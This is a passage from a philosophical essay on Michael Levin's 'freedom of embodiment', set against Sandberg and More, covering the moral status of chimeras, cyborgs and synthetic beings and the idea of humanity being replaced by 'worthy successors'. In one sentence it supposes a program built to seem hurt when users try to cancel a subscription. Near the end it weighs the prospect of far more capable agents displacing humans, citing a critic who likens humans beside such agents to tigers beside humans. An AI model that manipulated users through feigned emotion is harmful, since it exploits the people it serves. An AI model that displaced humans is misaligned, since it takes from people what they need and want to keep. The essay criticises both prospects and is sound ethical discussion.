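*Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals* (Riis, Simmons and Goodwin, 2008) provides some evidence of how people would use this freedom. In four studies, the researchers asked young, healthy people whether they would take drugs to enhance their own traits. Participants were much more reluctant to enhance traits they saw as fundamental to who they are, such as social comfort, than traits like concentration. In the figures Sandberg cites, far more students would enhance their mental sharpness than their kindness.

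Levin could reply that caring for others in practice requires memory and planning, and that the students may have thought they were already kind enough. But better memory and planning would help cruel people do harm as well as help kind people do good. His argument works only if the good effect is larger, and the survey gives no reason to expect that it would be.

The preference for changing less fundamental traits disappeared when Riis and colleagues used advertising taglines that presented a drug as enabling the person's fundamental self instead of enhancing it. This makes the survey a weaker basis for forecasts, including Sandberg's forecast that people will limit themselves. If a slogan can alter people's wishes about the traits that matter most to them, that is also a problem for any freedom based on those wishes.

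### More, Sandberg and Levin side by side

| | More | Sandberg | Levin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds it? | The definition names nobody | Informed, consenting adults | All sentient beings, if they wish |
| What grounds it? | Nothing, since it is an ability | Rights to life, happiness, liberty and one's own body | The chance origin of bodies, and the dependence of other freedoms on them |
| Must others help? | The definition gives no claim to help | No, they must only not interfere | Scientists must develop the means |
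| Does it cover minds? | Yes, including uploading | Yes, but he sets aside deliberate changes to motivation | Yes, mental limits as well as physical ones |

Levin gives freedom of embodiment to sentient beings, which is a problem because many of them cannot choose a body. He mentions the old practice of altering pigs' snouts so that they couldn't root in the soil. Freedom of embodiment could protect a pig from that, but the pig could never use it to choose a different snout. For such animals, the right is only a protection, and someone else has to judge which changes would suit them.

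Under Levin's theory of mind, freedom of embodiment might extend to a person's own organs. He told Thought Economics that people should take seriously the idea that some of their organs have a kind of experience. If livers were sentient, anyone who redesigned their own body would also be redesigning other beings with the same right. A rule that lets each being take whatever form suits its goals could not settle whose goals come first when they conflict.

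### A duty to provide and a duty to change

Sandberg observes that morphological freedom grows as technology does, much as freedom of speech grew to cover new media. Levin makes this growth an obligation, writing that scientists and other supporters of progress have a duty to "enable methods for liberation from arbitrary constraints" of evolution. This is more than Sandberg asks of anyone, but less than a right to treatment, because scientists could fulfill the duty by inventing a cure that most patients cannot afford. People could also still refuse, because making a method available doesn't force anyone to use it.

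Levin goes further and writes on the same page that "it is our duty to improve ourselves and our world", and he calls failing to pursue such improvement cowardly. Sandberg warns that a duty to become posthuman puts hesitant people in the wrong, and his warning applies here. Such a duty would also forbid changes in the wrong direction. If people had a duty to enlarge their minds, a woman who declined an implant would be at fault, and so would a man who gave up some of his intelligence for a quieter life.

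Levin may mean a duty of humanity as a whole, so that individuals could decline as long as enough others came forward, as in a village with a volunteer fire brigade. That reading fits his phrase "if they wish", but the compassion argument makes it hard to defend. If a larger mind would let someone relieve more suffering, other people have a reason to reproach that person for refusing it. Sandberg feared this kind of pressure from his health official. To avoid it, Levin would have to say that enhancing oneself for others' sake is admirable but optional.

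Biology might also make it hard for people to stay as they are. In a simulation by Levin's team, virtual cells built a body and maintained it for a while before it fell apart, although the model included no damage or noise. Levin suspects that cells lose cohesion once they have reached their goal. He told Ferriss that periodic reminders of the normal human pattern might prevent this, but that otherwise people might have to change shape after a few hundred years to go on living. He hopes the reminders would be enough. Flatworms are an encouraging sign, because they have rebuilt the same body for hundreds of millions of years. If reminders weren't enough, a right against interference would not allow a person to keep the same body and stay alive.

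### When the change alters the chooser

Levin compares radical change to a caterpillar becoming a butterfly. Much of the caterpillar's brain breaks down, yet the butterfly can remember what the caterpillar learned, in a form that suits a body with different needs. The caterpillar could say that it is about to stop existing, and the butterfly has memories of a life it never lived. In *The Space Of Possible Minds*, Levin points out that puberty also remodels people's brains and priorities, and asks whether the earlier person still exists. He advises people not to fear change and to take responsibility for guiding it.

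The example of puberty is reassuring about change in general, but nobody chooses puberty, so it can't show what makes a chosen change legitimate. Levin's freedom of embodiment allows beings to alter themselves in whatever way suits their personal goals. Suppose a teacher who wants to help her pupils has a surgeon add a third hemisphere to her brain, and afterwards she cares only about number theory. The operation badly failed the goals she had when she consented but serves her new goals very well, so we can't judge it by Levin's rule until we decide which goals count.

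Her earlier goals are the better standard because her consent expressed them. Sandberg's later chapter tends to support this view, since it rules out changes that undermine autonomy in the stricter sense. But some valuable changes would look like failures by this standard. Sandberg cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion that some ways of living have a value people cannot recognise until enhancement has extended their ability to think. Judging by the later goals would count such changes as successes, but it would also count any treatment that makes its recipients glad to have had it.

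If the change were reversible, the teacher could try the third hemisphere for a month, go back to her old brain and then decide, with some memory of both. But she might refuse to go back. She would have to authorise the reversal in advance, and the surgeon might then have to operate on an unwilling patient. Sandberg argues that some modifications would lose most of their meaning if people could undo them. His examples include Erik Sprague, the "Lizardman", who has made himself look reptilian with tattoos, implants and sharpened teeth.

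Levin also imagines someone linking minds with three friends to form a "super-cluster". One of the four might have agreed only to a trial, but if the cluster wants to stay together when the trial ends, there may be no separate person left who could ask to leave.

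## Moral status when beings are neither simply human nor simply machine

Levin applies freedom of embodiment to sentient beings, so anyone who uses the idea has to decide which beings are sentient and what others owe them. People usually judge this by what a being is made of and how it came to exist. Levin expects hybrid minds to make both criteria unreliable, and he has suggested several replacements since 2022.

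### Care as a measure of duty

*Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues, 2022), which Levin co-wrote, defines stress as the gap between a system's current state and its optimal one. "Care" is concern for relieving stress, and intelligence is the ability to find and pursue that relief. A bacterium short of sugar works to relieve only its own stress, while a more advanced agent can also work to relieve the stress of others. Levin and his co-authors think this takes no new kind of mechanism, only sensors that face outwards as well as inwards. Their ideal is the bodhisattva of Buddhist tradition, who vows to seek awakening for the sake of all sentient life.

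They then imagine a person whose spouse receives an engineered kidney. The person's responsibilities to the spouse presumably stay the same. Those responsibilities probably also stay the same if several more organs and part of the brain are replaced, and perhaps even if the whole brain is, as long as the new one works as the old one did. Doctor and colleagues conclude that neither what a being is made of nor how it originated can settle what we owe it. They suggest looking at how much care it can show to others, "either at present or as a latent potential".

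The example is convincing as long as the new brain preserves whatever made the spouse matter. If it produced the same affectionate conversation but had no experiences, many people would say that the spouse was gone.

Care for others also seems the wrong measure of moral status. It helps predict what kind of relationship we can have with a being, but torturing a hermit who cares about nobody is as wrong as torturing anyone else. Stress looks more promising, because the paper equates it with unhappiness, but only stress that a being feels gives others a reason to relieve it for that being's sake. The paper's definition is broader and counts even a thermostat in a cold room as under stress.

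### Two opposite mistakes

Levin took these ideas to a general audience in *The Space Of Possible Minds*, which Noema magazine published on 17 April 2024, according to the Levin Lab's *Science for the Public* list. The essay's central idea is synthbiosis, a word GPT-4 invented for him, which he uses for mutually beneficial relationships between radically different kinds of beings. He describes two opposite ways to get such relationships wrong.

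One mistake Levin describes is "objectophelia", an attachment to objects that seem to have minds but can't return a deep relationship. A widower who confides in a chatbot every evening might be an example. The other is to "only love your own kind", which Levin considers worse because it has led to so many moral failures. As a present-day example, he told Thought Economics that hospitals give some groups of patients less anaesthesia because staff assume they feel less pain.

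The victims in such cases could certainly suffer, so we can't use these cases to judge which mistake is worse when we don't know whether a being can suffer. Objectophelia could also do a lot of harm. A company could keep more subscribers by designing a program that seems hurt when they try to cancel, and money spent to avoid hurting it would not go to people or animals that can feel.

Levin's definition of objectophelia also concerns friendship more than moral status. Neither a newborn baby nor a trout can return a deep relationship, yet we can wrong the baby and perhaps the trout.

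### The man with 51 per cent implants

In *Ethics and the New Biology*, Levin told a class of ethics undergraduates that the problem they will face in their lifetimes is what to do about people like the man on his slide, who had various modifications, rather than what to do with language models on a server. He asked whether such a man stops being a "real human" at 51 per cent implants. In the version he gave Thought Economics, someone asks his neighbour George whether George's brain is more than half digital before deciding if they can stay friends. In *Unconventional Selves*, Levin adds that issuing "proof of humanity certificates" on this basis won't be feasible.

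Lawmakers have written rules close to the 51 per cent rule. Koplin and Savulescu (2019), in *Time to rethink the law on part-human chimeras*, report that British law restricts research on embryos that mix human and animal DNA unless the animal DNA predominates. Bills introduced in the US Congress in 2005 and 2016 would have banned some chimeras whose neural tissue was mostly human. Australian law banned putting animal cells into a human embryo but not putting human cells into an animal embryo, so a researcher could legally mix the two by starting with an animal embryo.

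These rules poorly explain why a being matters. But a percentage might still be a sensible trigger for a closer look, because an inspector can count cells but not experiences.

### What Levin says about AI

Levin is more cautious about present AI than his talk of minds everywhere might suggest. In the Noema essay he says he is not arguing that popular AI systems have "anything like a human mind", or that they use the processes by which living things construct themselves. He claims only that their different origin and composition are not enough to rule out their moral worth. This claim is modest because it is equally true of a pocket calculator, so something further has to count in a system's favour before anyone owes it anything.

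Levin answers the claim that AI only shuffles symbols by pointing out that children also begin by babbling and copying patterns, and that adults talk confidently about many things they have never experienced. This shows that imitation can come before understanding, but not that a language model is developing as a child does.

Levin's view became stranger in *Ingressing Minds* (2025), which rejects the conventional idea that genes and environment together explain what embodied minds can do. Closer to Truth's *Levin's Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, a summary that Levin verified on 3 July 2026, describes a non-physical space that contains mathematical truths and patterns of behaviour, some of which we would recognise as minds. On this view, people who have children or engineer AI build interfaces through which conscious minds enter the physical world, but don't make the minds themselves.

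Levin's evidence includes experiments on bubble sort, a program of about six lines that puts numbers in order. He told Thought Economics that such programs also do things nobody wrote into the code, including a form of delayed gratification. If so, a language model might have a mind that has little to do with its words. Developers train it to say it has no feelings, so its denial proves nothing, and by the same reasoning neither would a claim to be in pain.

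But unplanned behaviour doesn't have to come from a mind. Nobody wrote into the rules of chess that a king and rook can force checkmate against a lone king, yet it follows from them. Levin might answer that mathematical facts like this are what he means by a further source of abilities. But a fact about chess can't suffer, and his theory does not yet identify which interfaces let in something that can suffer.

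Even if the theory is right, it doesn't excuse the people who build the interfaces. Parents don't design their children's minds, and they are still responsible for bringing them into the world and looking after them.

### Should "human" mean "compassionate"?

On the Levin Lab page, Levin suggests that "human" should mean a being with at least a minimum capacity to work for the well-being of others, whatever its genes or parts. The being would also need to have a cognitive light cone of the right size and face the same existential struggles as we do. He presents this as a useful direction but says he doesn't know the right answer.

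He defends it by imagining someone who is about to spend the rest of their life on Mars and asks for a human companion. They wouldn't care about the companion's genome or organs. They would want someone who could share their concerns. That seems right about companions, but Levin also wants the definition to guide our responsibilities toward unfamiliar beings. Four cases show why it can't do both jobs:

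| | Has the minimum compassion? | Has duties? | Do others owe it anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn infant | Not yet | No | Yes |
| Cruel adult | Perhaps not | Yes | Yes |
| Pig in pain | Probably not | No | Yes |
| Kind cyborg | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The infant might qualify through the "latent potential" in the 2022 paper. But some infants with a fatal condition will live for only a few days, and their parents and doctors still owe them comfort.

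Whether a cruel adult counts as human under this definition depends on what "capacity" means. A man who could be kind but chooses not to be still has the capacity, and only a man who is incapable of compassion lacks it. Both men can understand that assault is forbidden and refrain from it, so both have a duty not to attack people. Their jailers also have a duty not to torture them. If no longer counting as human meant losing that protection, the definition would remove it from the people whom others are most tempted to mistreat.

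The definition handles cyborgs best, because someone with a largely engineered body can count as human by treating others with compassion. Compassion is a good reason to trust a being with responsibility, but what we owe a being depends much more on whether things can go well or badly from its own point of view.

Levin does consider the pig, and on the same page he calls factory farming a far bigger problem than anything happening to skin cells in his laboratory. The Closer to Truth summary calls for a theory of consciousness that would let us work out, from a scientific description of any system, how much compassion we owe it and what moral behaviour we can expect from it. It treats these as separate questions, and a single test of compassion could not answer both.

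His remarks on the law concern responsibility too. Courts already recognise diminished capacity, and Levin expects them to face enhanced capacity as well. If someone with a third brain hemisphere could have foreseen an accident that no ordinary person could, a court might hold only that person responsible, but it wouldn't follow that their injuries mattered more than anyone else's.

### Can persuadability ground moral status?

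Levin's axis of persuadability is an even less suitable measure of moral status. According to the Levin Lab page, a system's place on it depends on the observer, who may lack the skill to find the method that works best. Levin compares estimating another being's intelligence to taking an IQ test oneself.

Whether a being feels pain doesn't depend on an observer's skill at recognising it. Newborns could feel pain even when many doctors thought they barely could. Partly because of that belief, surgeons operated on some newborns with little or no anaesthesia well into the twentieth century.

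The axis also measures how people can influence a system, not how much it can suffer. A woman with advanced dementia may not respond to argument or most training but still be frightened and in pain. A software agent might revise its plans whenever someone gives it a good reason, without feeling anything. Levin says that at the upper end of the axis, control gives way to a relationship in which each mind can change the other, but the woman with dementia may have little capacity for such a relationship.

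Experiments on persuasion could still supply evidence of what a being feels. If an injured animal will work for a painkiller but not for a dummy pill, it is probably in pain. The evidence comes from what motivates the animal, and its rank on the axis of persuadability doesn't matter.

### Rats and pigs with human cells

Bioethicists who study chimeras agree with Levin that origin and material are the wrong tests of moral status. Savulescu and Sawai (2023), in *Animus*, discuss an experiment in which Sergiu Pașca's research group transplanted human brain organoids, small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells, into rats. Up to a sixth of a rat's cortex was human, and the transplanted tissue could affect the rat's behaviour. Yet the rats scored no better than others on learning tests, and Pașca reported no sign that they were suffering.

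Savulescu and Sawai conclude that moral status depends on "function, not structure". Consciousness is enough for some moral status, but full status requires more, which may include self-consciousness, rationality, moral capacity or advanced empathy. Compassion in Levin's sense could be another condition for full status, but the rat doesn't need it to have a claim against needless pain. Savulescu and Sawai want researchers to test the mental abilities of new beings before killing them. Koplin and Savulescu note that mice with human glial cells, which support neurons, did learn and remember better, so the result in the rats can't replace such tests.

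On a degree account, moral status rises with a being's capacities. On a threshold account, every being above a certain level has full status, regardless of extra ability. Levin's continuum fits a degree account most naturally, but then someone with a third brain hemisphere might matter more than their unenhanced neighbour. A threshold account avoids this result but requires a line. Levin thinks there is no such line in nature, but people can still have good reasons to draw one. Most countries, for example, set the voting age at 18 without assuming that people suddenly gain good judgement at that age.

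Koplin and Wilkinson (2019), in *Moral uncertainty and the farming of human-pig chimeras*, ask what to do when nobody knows a being's moral status. Scientists hope to disable the genes a pig embryo needs to grow an organ such as a kidney, and add human stem cells that would grow a human one instead. Some human cells might end up in the pig's brain, and we would then be unsure what mental capacities the animal had and which capacities matter for moral status.

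Farmers could kill the chimeras young, before any advanced abilities appeared. Koplin and Wilkinson respond by imagining a clinic that grows human infants for their kidneys and kills them a few minutes after birth. Almost nobody would accept this, although the infants have not developed advanced abilities either. In a second version, the clinic uses pigs with no human brain tissue, but sometimes the pig method fails and it uses an infant instead. Most people would presumably want this to happen very rarely. So before farming the chimeras, we should be very confident that they lack the capacity for advanced abilities.

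Ordinary pigs raise the same doubt. Some can use a joystick to move a cursor to a target. In one foraging experiment, large pigs learned to follow a smaller pig that knew where the food was and push it aside. The smaller pigs then tended to wait to approach the food until their rival was far away, out of sight or busy. Chimeras could also save lives, whereas pork only gives people the pleasure of eating it. Koplin and Wilkinson conclude that we should worry less about the chimeras, more about the pigs, or both.

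Their approach has the advantage of not requiring a complete theory of consciousness, but it works only if we can tell serious possibilities from remote ones. If every cell and sorting program might have a mind, and that possibility were enough to warrant protection, a surgeon could not remove an appendix with a clear conscience.

### Beings who did not choose their bodies

We can know that a being has moral status without knowing how to treat it well. In *What do we owe to Novel Synthetic Beings*, McKeown argues that how we should treat a being depends on its body as well as its mind. McKeown takes sentience to be necessary for moral status. On this view, harvesting wheat may matter *for* the wheat, since it stops the plant functioning, but it doesn't matter *to* the wheat. A sentient being's body, though, affects what it can do and therefore what it comes to value.

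McKeown's example is Samantha, the operating system in the film *Her*, who loves a man called Theodore. Her mind runs across a network, and she can love hundreds of other people at once without, in her view, loving him any less. Theodore can't understand this. Locking Samantha in a small room would mean nothing to her, but cutting her off from the network might be very cruel. McKeown warns that when we can't understand a synthetic being's preferences, we shouldn't conclude that it has none.

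Someone also has to decide what kind of body such a being will start with. Levin complains that cosmic rays and other accidents gave humans their bodies without regard for their well-being. A sentient robot could make a stronger complaint, because someone would have chosen its body. Suppose a company builds one for a warehouse, with wheels that can't cross the doorstep and a battery only the company can charge. Under freedom of embodiment, the robot may change its body. But a right to be left alone would do little to help it, since it would need money, parts and a mechanic to make the change.

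The company could also design the robot to want only warehouse work. Its body would then suit its personal goals perfectly, and by Levin's rule it would have no reason to complain. Sandberg limited morphological freedom to informed, consenting adults, and nobody can consent to the desires they start life with. So freedom of embodiment needs a further rule about what makers may build.

Gaillard (2025) writes about organoids and organs-on-chips in *Bioengineering ethics for the age of microphysiological systems*, and wants bioengineers to ask at the design stage whether a thing is good to build and whether another design would avoid harm. If brain tissue in a dish developed sensibility or began to feel pain, it would no longer be a mere tool, and researchers would have to weigh its well-being too. This suggests that the company should not give the robot desires that serve only the company,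 and should leave it some practical way to change.

The company might reply that the design can't have wronged this particular robot, because with a different design it would never have existed. That reply has some force if the robot's life is worth living, but it doesn't excuse the company for refusing the robot a new battery later.

### Who will control these powers?

3:16am's *Biology 1* puts the worry raised mildly by that company example much more angrily. The essay accuses biologists of treating their work as neutral while they learn to control living things at every level, from cells to behaviour. It predicts that authoritarian governments will take over these tools as they have taken over digital ones, and it mentions supersoldiers and official standards of biological normality. Ethics committees check consent and risk but don't consider who will hold the power. The essay credits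 Levin with seeing some of the dangers of merging individuals into collectives, but calls his hopes for good relations with new minds naive.

The essay moves too quickly from controlling cells to controlling citizens, since a signal that makes frog cells build an eye gives the police no new way to predict dissent. But its main point applies directly to the anatomical compiler. A machine that could give people any body they wanted would also let a government choose their bodies for them. In forecasting "complete freedom of embodiment", Levin assumes that people will design their own bodies.

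Levin has said little to ease this worry. Asked on the Levin Lab page what keeps him up at night, he answers that he fears failing to bring these discoveries to the people who need them. He agrees that possible harms need watching, but doesn't discuss who would own the technology. His point about sick people waiting for treatment is a good reason not to stop the research, but also a reason to settle early who controls the results, because patients who depend on a treatment are in a weak position to bargain over it.

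### Worthy successors

Levin sometimes considers the possibility that new beings will replace humans rather than share the world with them. In the Noema essay, he writes that the best long-term outcome he could hope for is that highly intelligent, creative and compassionate agents with meaningful lives replace humanity. He compares this to what parents want for their children, and thinks only fear and "a weird allegiance to bloodlines" would make anyone refuse every possible successor. He returned to the subject in March 2025 in *Unfolding New Paradigms of Posthuman Intelligence*, an episode of Faggella's podcast series about what would make a "worthy successor" to humanity.

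Levin later described to Thought Economics an imaginary council of Neanderthals debating the arrival of *Homo sapiens*. One member is horrified that Neanderthals will disappear. Another would rather see the Earth full of these more capable people, and a third suggests interbreeding. Levin said that some change is inevitable, but that he was not telling anyone which option to choose.

3:16am answers that humans would have no more say in how they lived with far more intelligent agents than tigers have in how they live with humans. If the new beings were weaker than us, we would probably enslave them. Levin can say that he hopes only for compassionate successors, but this makes the outcome good by definition and doesn't explain how anyone would bring it about. Intelligence alone won't guarantee compassion, and the summary of the podcast interview in organism.earth's *Unfolding New Paradigms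 of Posthuman Intelligence* (2025) lists whether intelligence leads to empathy among the questions discussed. It also matters whether the successors would be sentient, because if they felt nothing, none of them would have a life that was going well, however intelligent they were.

The comparison with children also obscures the difference between outliving people and displacing them. Most parents hope their children will outlive them and do better than they did, but they don't expect their children to force them out of their home. If humans changed gradually over many generations, each by choice, nobody would have to lose anything they wanted to keep. But if new beings took the land and energy that unmodified people needed, those people would have a serious complaint, however admirable the newcomers were. Levin's own principle supports that complaint, because the freedom to choose one's body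 has to include the freedom to keep an unmodified one.
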